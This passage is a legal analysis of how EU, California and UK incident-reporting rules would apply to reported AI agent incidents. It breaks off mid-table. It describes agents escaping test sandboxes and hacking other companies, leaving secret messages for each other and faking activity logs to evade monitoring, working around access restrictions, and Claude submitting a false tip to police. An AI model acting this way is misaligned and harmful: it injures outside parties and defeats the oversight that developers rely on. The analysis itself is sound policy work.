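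This case depends on the word "infringement". EU equality law prohibits a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it objectively. If a difference of one percentage point breaks that law, the rights limb applies, because that limb does not require serious harm. The provider's lawyer could argue that such a small difference is not a "particular disadvantage", or that the reporting duty is meant for larger infringements.

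If the tool did break the law, the reporting deadline would depend on where the harm occurred. Article 73 allows two days instead of fifteen to report a "widespread infringement", which can mean the same operator causing the same kind of harm in at least three member states at once. The Act is less clear on whether a widespread infringement must be reported if it isn't also a serious incident. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes the guidance as covering reports of both.

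### An escape from a test environment

In the earlier example, a model escapes from an isolated network during a security test and copies files from another company's servers. Engineers stop it, nobody is hurt, and the other company's services keep running.

The health and infrastructure criteria don't apply. The property criterion probably doesn't either, unless the clean-up was expensive and financial loss counts as harm to property. The rights criterion might apply if the files contained personal data, because the GDPR protects a fundamental right. Someone would still have to identify who had breached an obligation. The company that was broken into may have had adequate security, and the developer never decided to collect the data.

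The Code is clearer, since its definition of a "serious cybersecurity breach" includes cyberattacks and such breaches have a five-day reporting deadline. A signatory would still have to decide whether this breach was serious, which probably depends on what the model accessed and copied.

The Act may also not have applied during the test at all, because it excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". A developer would argue that it was running a laboratory test of an unreleased model. The AI Office could answer that the test left the laboratory when the model entered someone else's servers, although legislators probably wrote the exception for real-world testing with planned trials in mind. The developer's argument would be much weaker if the model was already on sale.

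Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office decided that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin also reports that lawyers think the research exemption excludes testing from the Act.

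Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI's decision to report it is weak evidence that the Act required a report, because a company may report an event it had no duty to report. Discussing the disputed wiki report, Hennis suggested that OpenAI might do this because it had just said publicly that it needed to disclose more, and a narrow reading of the definition of a serious incident would have looked bad.

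OpenAI did not file a report about another event. Independent researchers said that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. Euractiv inferred that the company may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. If OpenAI's account is correct, the agents did nothing that meets any part of the definition. If the researchers are right, the event may still have been only a near miss, which Article 55 does not require companies to report.

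The AI Office can still ask about such events. By late November, the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Whether a developer can test the rights limb

The objection to including breaches of fundamental rights obligations in the definition of a serious incident is that a company must then report something its own data cannot show. A developer can search its logs for crashes, blocked requests and signs of hacking, but usually not for discrimination. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, has the tool's scores, but the employers know who got an interview, and perhaps nobody has recorded the applicants' ethnicity.

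The wording makes this worse, because even a provider with the data would need a legal opinion to interpret it. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the more general difficulty of assessing uniformly when an incident becomes serious. Two providers with identical figures could reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

Supporters of the limb can answer that a more measurable test would miss the harms the limb is meant to cover. If the law counted only cases in which at least 50 people each lost €10,000, the hiring tool would never qualify, because nobody can identify the 80 people who lost an interview or put a price on each loss. The vague wording at least lets a regulator argue that the pattern as a whole was an infringement.

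That answer is convincing about the definition, but the developer still has no data. The Omnibus helps a little, because its new Article 4a lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias if anonymous or synthetic data isn't enough. But nobody else is allowed access to that data, so an employer that collected it under this rule could not simply pass it to the developer. Employers could perhaps share anonymous totals instead, which would be enough for the calculation in the table above.

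The Act also requires deployers to tell the provider about serious incidents they identify, but the Omnibus postponed this duty until December 2027 for employers using hiring tools. Even then, a single employer with four missing interviews would have nothing to report. An equality body may be better placed to notice the pattern, because it can receive complaints about several employers. Under the amended Article 77, it can obtain documentation it needs for its work through the market surveillance authority, which can request that documentation from the provider.

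## Applying California's definition to the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's emergency services office concluded that this was not a "critical safety incident", the kind of event SB 53 requires developers to report. Journalists have paraphrased that term in ways that change its meaning, so this section starts from the enacted text.

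### The four kinds of reportable event

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, contains a four-part definition. The short names in this table are only labels.

| Limb | Event | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" materialises | Harm that results from it |
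| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, except in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour | None, but the event must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Property includes intangible property, so lost data could count towards the $1 billion. The model must also do one of the following:

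- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's fifteen-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify a suitable authority, such as a police force, within 24 hours. The developer must also explain why it thinks the event qualifies. Members of the public can submit reports to the Office of Emergency Services too, but the Office does not have to review them.

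KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the reporting duty as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which leaves out the deception limb. According to KQED, the law also expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. In the enacted text, the evaluation exception applies only to the deception limb. If a model escaped during a safety test and injured a technician, the developer would have to report it under the loss-of-control limb.

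### The limbs that require harm

The part of the definition that covers model weights does not fit the intrusion. The agents were looking for the answers to a test, and even if they had copied a frontier model's weights, the theft would have qualified only if it had caused death or injury.

The loss-of-control part of the definition is a closer match. SB 53 does not define loss of control, but the phrase seems to fit agents that leave a closed test and break into another company. The intrusion still does not meet this part of the definition because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, it caused no physical injury.

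Under this limb, the kind of harm matters more than the amount. A bodily injury need not be serious, so a single broken wrist would be enough. An escape that caused $900 million in damage but hurt nobody would not qualify under this limb or the catastrophe limb. A developer's duty to report an escape can therefore depend on which computers its agents reach. If the same agents had broken into a hospital and disrupted one patient's treatment, OpenAI might have had to file a report.

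The intrusion does not meet the catastrophe part of the definition because the harm was too small. The agents' conduct resembles two of the three kinds the law lists, since they attacked another company's computers without human direction and evaded their developer's control. But Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited, and nobody has suggested that it approached $1 billion.

The risk in this limb is one of mass casualties or enormous losses, and it is hard to argue that such a risk has materialised before harm on that scale occurs. A lawyer who wanted to include the intrusion could still point out that the limb refers to "harm" without repeating the figures. The losses must also come from a single incident, so a hundred separate intrusions costing $20 million each would not qualify, even though they would add up to $2 billion.

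The intrusion hurt nobody, so it would have fallen below any casualty threshold. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators later lowered it to 50 and counted serious injuries as well as deaths.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

The deception clause is the only part of the definition that OpenAI's agents could plausibly have met. An event must meet three conditions to fall under it.

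California's definition requires that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena considered this condition in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the agents might just have used every available means of solving the task. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, published an independent report. According to Mission Local, the report found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers use such logs to monitor their models, so this evidence makes it much easier to argue that the condition was met.

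The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. That was a test of hacking rather than of deceiving OpenAI, and Arnold and Llerena think the condition is arguably met. OpenAI could reply that rewarding models for exploiting software flaws also encourages them to exploit flaws in the test, but then the exception would cover almost anything a model did during a hacking test.

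The exception fits another test better. KQED describes a test in April in which a researcher asked Mythos, an Anthropic model then at an early stage, to escape from a closed computer environment and send a message. Mythos did so, then built a way to reach the wider internet. The researcher wanted to elicit the breakout, but Anthropic would have a weaker case for excluding what Mythos did next. Without such an exception, developers would have to consider filing a report whenever a test succeeded in eliciting deception, and they might run fewer tests.

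Finally, the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the damage it could do, and they think this intrusion was far from an event that kills dozens of people. But Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, and they behaved in a way that the law associates with catastrophe.

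The law also doesn't specify a baseline for the increase. A regulator could compare the risk after the event with the developer's last assessment or with what the developer's previous model could do. If the last assessment is the baseline, a developer that had already rated the risk as high could argue that the event demonstrated no increase, while a developer that had underestimated the risk would have to report.

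Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, gave the state's conclusion at a legislative hearing on 10 August. The conclusion is clearly right for the parts of the definition that require harm. It is less secure for the part about deception, because Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their evidence about the faked logs. The Office does not appear to have published its reasoning on each part.

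Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the intrusion qualified, OpenAI's report was probably overdue by then. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, so a fifteen-day deadline would have expired no later than 5 August. OpenAI could argue for a later deadline if it found the faked logs after 21 July and had no earlier reason to suspect deception.

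### Scrutiny without a mandatory report

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. According to KQED, this was days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and described more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours. OpenAI published its account five days later, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

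These voluntary disclosures gave the public more information than SB 53 would have. A mandatory report would have gone to the state confidentially and could have been a few sentences long.

OpenAI also decided what the outside researchers could examine. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood looked at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had responded. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did during those days, but it cannot show whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

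State attorneys general had their own powers to request information from OpenAI, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states had demanded it. The coalition's account shows why outsiders needed the information. The coalition said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, whereas OpenAI had attributed the intrusion to an internal test of several models, at least one of them unreleased.

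California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose September investigation led to a subpoena, had already approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

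Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, describes claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Bonta can pursue both without showing that OpenAI owed a report under SB 53. He alleges that:

- the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses;
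- OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped;
- OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards;
- OpenAI obstructed the investigation by refusing to describe all the incidents it knew about.

According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the complaint describes OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information". The response allegedly also included blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

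According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Bonta's press release says "at least 80". If the allegation is accurate, the state learned of most of these events only because one of them had become public and led to an investigation. The figure doesn't show how serious the events were, and some may have been brief escapes that affected no one outside the company.

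OpenAI has acknowledged that its models carried out the intrusion, but no court has ruled on Bonta's other claims. In a statement to CNBC that Smalley quotes, OpenAI said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

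Bonta wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. A judge could instead count each person OpenAI misled as a violation, which would produce a much larger sum.

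Private groups have also sued. An AI safety group had sued OpenAI over the intrusion by October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). In November four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, prepared a wider case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks a court order to stop the companies' alleged violations. Its opening pages cite news reports for specific incidents, including that OpenAI's agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico and gained access to an Australian government health database, so the complaint is better evidence of what journalists had uncovered than of what happened inside the companies.

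### The events that emerged afterwards

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts recording what its models had done. It found the three intrusions that it reported on 30 July.

That scan missed a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found transcripts of it in August while collecting material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them and found no other case as severe.

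SB 53 was in force in January, but its deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. Even if the law had covered the fourth intrusion, Anthropic would not have been late after seven months. A developer that searches its records less thoroughly will find fewer incidents and so have fewer deadlines to meet.

The four intrusions would probably not meet the first condition of the definition's deception limb. Anthropic concluded that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions and that each case involved a single copy of the model. If Anthropic's assessment of its own model is correct, these cases are further from the legal definition than OpenAI's.

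In another case, the first to publish was an outside evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. SB 53 puts the reporting duty only on developers, so an evaluator that sees such behaviour does not have to tell California.

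Mission Local reports that Meta has also publicised cases in which its systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and that SB 53 did not cover them. The law also did not cover OpenAI's takeover of a German website in May, which Reuters revealed in September.

### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less severe events. They fall into four groups:

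- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged that the events had "minimal real-world impact" and did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

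One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. ABC News reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip claiming to recall seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it.

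| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its account | 83 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, and Anthropic notified the police nine days after learning of it. A law with SB 53's deadline of fifteen days from discovery would have given Anthropic until 13 October. It would therefore have permitted the delay the police objected to, unless it also required companies to look for such events.

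The tip is well outside SB 53 because it injured nobody and Claude misled the police rather than its developer. Haiku may also be too small to count as a frontier model. If detectives had believed the tip and someone had been hurt in an arrest, Anthropic could still have argued that it had not lost control of Claude, because Claude's instructions did not rule out what it did.

The police and Anthropic disagree more about whose view of severity should count than about the facts. Anthropic thought a spam message that nobody read had little impact. The police pointed to grieving families and the need to keep false information out of investigations. SB 53 leaves the first assessment to the developer, and an affected organisation has no say unless it hears about the event.

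### SB 1047 and the case for a narrow law

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to Mission Local, it would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, undergo annual outside audits, and keep a way to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

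Wiener now thinks the veto was a mistake and that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because it would have given the state several ways to act. His view seems to have hardened over the summer. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was "meaningful and impactful", but that the work was not finished. He was running for Congress and campaigning on AI safety when he spoke to Mission Local.

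SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can know how officials would have applied it. The best argument for the bill may be its audits rather than its reporting rule. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that mandatory audits could have helped prevent such losses of control. A legally mandated auditor might also have been able to examine OpenAI's safeguards, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine.

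In his message vetoing SB 1047, quoted by KQED, Newsom warned that a law focused on the largest models could create "a false sense of security". That criticism was reasonable, and it also applies to SB 53 because it has its own compute test.

The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection makes a better case for a narrow law. It describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" by design. The bill followed a working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, and it relies on transparency rather than detailed rules. A short list of grave events is also easier to pass into law and gives the state office less work. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing SB 1047, because he thinks the federal government should regulate AI.

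The intrusion received plenty of scrutiny without a mandatory report, which supporters of a narrow law could also cite. But that scrutiny depended on a victim able to detect the attack and willing to make it public. The Philadelphia police, by contrast, didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them.

In another defence of SB 53, Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's annual review covers only the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers, not the definitions of "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk". The review could bring more models under the law and still leave an event like the Hugging Face intrusion unreported. To change that, legislators would have to amend the incident definition without prompting from the review.

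### New York's wording and OpenAI's request

New York's RAISE Act would probably have produced the same answer. Arnold and Llerena found that New York, Illinois and California define a critical safety incident identically. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies only to events that meet the definition. The states could still reach different answers if their officials interpret the part of the definition about deception differently.

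Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but publicly called for SB 53 to be strengthened after the intrusion. Removing the injury requirement from the loss-of-control part of the definition would probably make an event like the Hugging Face intrusion reportable, but shorter deadlines or larger fines would not. Any change could be short-lived if Congress adopted the preemption OpenAI has proposed.

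### The first summary report

The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first summary of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027 and another each year after that, according to California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of reports that agencies owe the legislature. The summary will combine and anonymise the incidents the Office has reviewed.

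If the Office keeps to its position, it will not count the Hugging Face intrusion. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that no event in 2026 met the definition, that a developer failed to report one that did, or that one occurred but nobody discovered it.

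## Testing how much a threshold misses

To interpret a low number of reports, officials need to know something about unreported events. They can compare the official count with someone else's, examine events that fell just short of the threshold, or check whether publicly known events would have met it. Much of the evidence comes from UK cybersecurity law, which has a longer record than any AI incident law.

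### Comparing official reports with another count

Since May 2018 the UK's NIS Regulations have required operators of essential services to report serious disruptions to the authority for their sector. In England, hospitals report to the health department, while companies that run internet infrastructure report to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The authorities pass these reports on to GCHQ, an intelligence agency. Because GCHQ is exempt from freedom-of-information law, Ali and Hicks sent 22 requests to the sector authorities and related bodies in September 2025. The last answers arrived in late November. Together, the answers showed 103 reports for 2024, of which 30 concerned cybersecurity.

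| Sector | Reports in 2024 | About cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Health, Scotland | 34 | 7 |
| All sectors, Northern Ireland | 33 | 8 |
| Transport, England and Wales | 11 | 3 |
| Water, England and Wales | 9 | 3 |
| Health, England | 6 | 5 |
| Digital service providers | 5 | 2 |
| Digital infrastructure | 4 | 2 |
| Civil aviation | 1 | 0 |
| Energy, Great Britain | 0 | 0 |
| Water, Scotland | 0 | 0 |
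| Total | 103 | 30 |

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, separately recorded 89 "significant" or "highly significant" incidents in its 2024 reporting year. That is 59 more than the 30 reported under the regulations, so Ali and Hicks suggest that operators may not have reported around two-thirds of these incidents under them. The NCSC's figure rose to 204 the following year, and Ali and Hicks think the true shortfall is probably larger.

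However, the two figures measure different things. The NCSC's year ran from September 2023 to August 2024, so it shares only eight months with the calendar year that Ali and Hicks studied. The NCSC also helps large companies and public bodies that the NIS Regulations do not cover. The 89 could therefore include an attack on a supermarket chain that had no duty to report it.

The 30 reports also have problems. They cover at most 26 separate events, because five of them are the Scottish health boards' reports about the breach at SMS-Teknik. Three of Ofcom's four reports were voluntary, and Ofcom did not disclose whether the voluntary ones included the two about cybersecurity. One Scottish report concerned an infected plugin that had added cryptocurrency-mining software and links to adult content to a corporate website, which seems unlikely to have interrupted anyone's healthcare.

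Even the total number of NIS reports is uncertain. An earlier freedom-of-information answer listed 20 reports to the Scottish Government in 2024, but the government's health officials gave Ali and Hicks a figure of 34 for health boards alone, which may cover a longer period.

Subtraction also works only if all 30 reports describe incidents on the NCSC's list, and some probably do not, including the one about the plugin. If only ten of the 30 were on the list, operators would have failed to report 79 of the 89 incidents rather than 59. But if half of the 89 incidents affected organisations outside the regulations, the threshold would not explain why those went unreported.

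A better test would match the two lists incident by incident. Suppose 40 of the NCSC's incidents affected organisations covered by the regulations, and the sector authorities had received reports of 16 of them. The authorities would then have received reports of 40% of the relevant incidents that the NCSC knew about.

Matching the two lists also gives an estimate of how many incidents are on neither. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many turn up in the next. If the authorities know of 26 incidents, the NCSC knows of 40 and 16 are on both lists, the estimated total is 26 × 40 ÷ 16 = 65. The two lists together contain 50 different incidents, which leaves about 15 that nobody reported to either.

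The estimate is reliable only if being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. In the UK it probably does, because the authorities send their reports to GCHQ. If this raised the overlap from 16 to 20, the estimated total would fall to 52, even though the real number of incidents had stayed the same. The calculation also needs details that only officials have. The Drinking Water Inspectorate, citing national security, refused to tell Ali and Hicks even what types of attack it had recorded.

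Comparing the types of incident needs less information. In England, all five cyberattacks that met the health department's thresholds in 2024 were ransomware. In the NCSC's following reporting year, ransomware made up only about 10% of significant incidents, according to a chart in its annual review. Ali and Hicks also examined the 14 real attacks that the US cyber agency, CISA, described in its 2024 advisories, and found five cases of ransomware and five of espionage. CISA chose which attacks to publicise, so its advisories are not a representative sample. But a rule about interrupted services would likely produce this contrast.

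AI has no independent count of incidents as good as the NCSC's. Public databases rely heavily on news coverage. Ali and Hicks cite an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public, and note that the company's revenue, its industry and the type of incident affect which ones do. From January 2027, researchers will be able to compare California's first summary of critical safety incidents with the events that AI companies disclosed voluntarily in 2026. Most of the entries in both lists will come from the same companies, so an event they failed to notice would be missing from both.

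### Examining events just below the threshold

Organisations reported 54 incidents to England's health department in 2024, including 48 that fell below its thresholds. The six that met them were the five ransomware attacks and a power cut.

Two other authorities gave Ali and Hicks similar figures.

| Authority | Met the threshold | Fell below it |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Health and Social Care | 6 | 48 |
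| Drinking Water Inspectorate | 9 | 5 |
| Information Commissioner (digital service providers) | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 59 |

At these three authorities, about three-quarters of the reports were about events below the threshold. All five of the water inspectorate's reports below the threshold were about cybersecurity, compared with three of the nine that met it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a test based on disruption can exclude cyber incidents in particular.

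The figures do not show how many of the 59 events mattered. The health department described its 54 reports only as a mix of cybersecurity and wider problems. To measure what its threshold misses, the department would have to read the 48 lower-level reports and decide which it needed to know about. Suppose it judged 12 of them important, as well as all six above the threshold. It would then have learned about six of the 18 important events from mandatory reports alone.

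That figure would still be too optimistic, because reporting incidents below the threshold is voluntary and some organisations never do it. In a government survey, ten of 13 digital service providers said the regulations had not changed their attitude to reporting these incidents to their regulator, and only one had become more likely to report them. The method also works only if an authority accepts and keeps reports it has no right to demand.

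### The UK's 2022 review

The UK Government had already concluded that its thresholds missed too many incidents. Its *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, which a minister approved in March 2022, found that regulators had received "little-to-no reports" because the thresholds were "too high" and the definition of a reportable incident was "too narrow", requiring an actual disruption to the service. A company had no duty to report an intruder who took control of its network if the service kept running.

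Before the regulations took effect, officials forecast 39 reportable incidents a year based on NCSC data, or as many as 1,348 based on a survey of businesses. The review estimated that there were about 13. A shortfall against a forecast is weak evidence that a threshold is too high, since the forecast may have been wrong. Here the higher forecast was about 35 times the lower, so officials had little idea what to expect.

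Some reports may also have been missing for reasons that lowering a threshold would not fix. More than half of the digital service providers in the survey said they had not found it easy to tell whether the regulations covered them. Slaughter and May's *Is the NIS regime working?* suggests this may explain why only 169 of roughly 1,200 covered organisations were registered as digital service providers. The review also found signs that organisations feared fines if they reported an incident, although regulators had issued no penalties under the regulations.

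The review's figures weaken the argument that a lower threshold would cost companies too much. Officials estimated that each report cost an organisation about £54 in staff time. At 13 reports a year, the total was under £1,000, while organisations were spending an estimated £101 million a year on extra security because of the regulations. Even 1,348 reports would have cost only about £73,000. These estimates cover writing and approving a report but not investigating the incident, which the review assumed a company would mostly do anyway. They also exclude the time regulators spend reading the reports.

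### Counting reports before and after a change

An authority can also lower its threshold and see how many more reports arrive. Sector authorities in the UK can do this by revising their guidance, without new legislation. Ofcom lowered its thresholds after several digital infrastructure outages fell below them and went unreported. According to Wiggin's *Ofcom lowers thresholds for reporting Network and Information Systems incidents*, Ofcom believed these outages could have significantly affected essential services.

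Under one of the new thresholds described in Pinsent Masons' *Cyber incident reporting guide updated for UK digital infrastructure sector*, the registry for a top-level domain, such as .uk, must report losing at least 25% of its capacity to answer requests for web addresses for 15 minutes or longer. Ofcom expected the change to bring in more reports.

The thresholds appear to have been lowered in 2023, so the change should have affected the 2024 figures. Ofcom received one mandatory report in 2024. That could still be an increase if there had been none before, and 2024 may have been a quiet year, but the lower thresholds did not lead to many reports.

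The 2022 review estimated 13 incidents a year, and Ali and Hicks found 103 reports for 2024, almost eight times as many. The lower thresholds may have contributed to the increase, but the national totals can't be used to measure how much. The review based its estimate on incidents that the NCSC recorded in 2019, while Ali and Hicks added up figures from separate authorities and counted one breach five times. The number of attacks also changed between 2019 and 2024.

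The effect of a rule change can be easier to measure when the rules are relaxed than when they are tightened. In June 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration relaxed parts of its rules on reporting crashes that involve automated driving. Analysts can apply the new rules to older reports to see how many crashes would no longer qualify. For example, if 300 of 1,000 crashes that were reportable under the old rules would not qualify under the new ones, the new threshold would miss 30% of the crashes that the old one caught. That figure does not depend on how many crashes happened later. A fall in the number of reports after the change would not by itself mean that there were fewer crashes.

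An authority that lowers its threshold has no earlier records of the events that now qualify, because companies did not have to report them. It can instead mark each new report that would also have met the old threshold. If 40 of the first 100 reports would have met it, the old threshold would have missed the other 60. This method compares both thresholds on the same events, but it leaves out any event that companies fail to report under the new one.

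### From "actual" effects to events "capable of" causing them

The UK's NIS Regulations define an incident as an event with an "actual adverse effect" on the security of network and information systems. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would add events "capable of having" an adverse effect and count effects on a system's operation as well as its security, according to Ali and Hicks. The bill would also cover data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT systems, and critical suppliers.

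Under the new definition, a water company might have to report an intruder in the network that controls its pumps before the intruder had touched anything. But companies would still only have to report significant incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Regulators would have to decide how serious a potential effect must be for an incident to count as significant. If they set that level too high, intrusions like this one could still go unreported, which is the problem the new definition is meant to solve.

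Organisations would have to send an initial notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, and the NCSC would receive both at the same time as the regulator. That should help the government respond to an attack. It would also make the NCSC's count less useful to researchers as an independent check on those reports, because more of the NCSC's information would come from the reports themselves.

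The bill was not yet law at the end of November 2026, so there are no reports under the new definition to compare with the old ones. Business Quarter reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the House of Lords was due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December.

The government has also proposed using the bill to deal with AI incidents. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government would set up a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and would consider how the bill could protect essential services against emerging threats (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A week later the government tabled an amendment intended to help it understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and stop them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against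 AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation would follow after consultation with industry.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece, describes a new clause that would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that is right, officials could examine an event without waiting for it to meet a reporting threshold, but they would still need some other way of learning about it.

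### A stress test with ten known events

Counting reports is of little use when a law is new and few reports have been filed under it. Gomez and colleagues instead wrote their own criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tested them on incidents that were already public.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Was AI a causal factor, and with what confidence? |
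| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude this kind of use, such as military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did the event involve help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of the developer's control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other incidents within a set period? |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic? |
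| 6. Spread | Does containing it require countries to coordinate? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Would permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? |

Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible criteria from AI law, incident databases and older fields such as public health and finance. They left out intent because people responding to an incident can rarely establish it quickly. International health rules likewise apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

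Each incident could have one of three results. "Escalate" meant the incident needed international coordination, "alert" meant other countries should receive information or help, and "discard" meant no international response was necessary. For each incident, Gomez and colleagues asked which criterion would decide the result and what evidence would have been available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

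| Event | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
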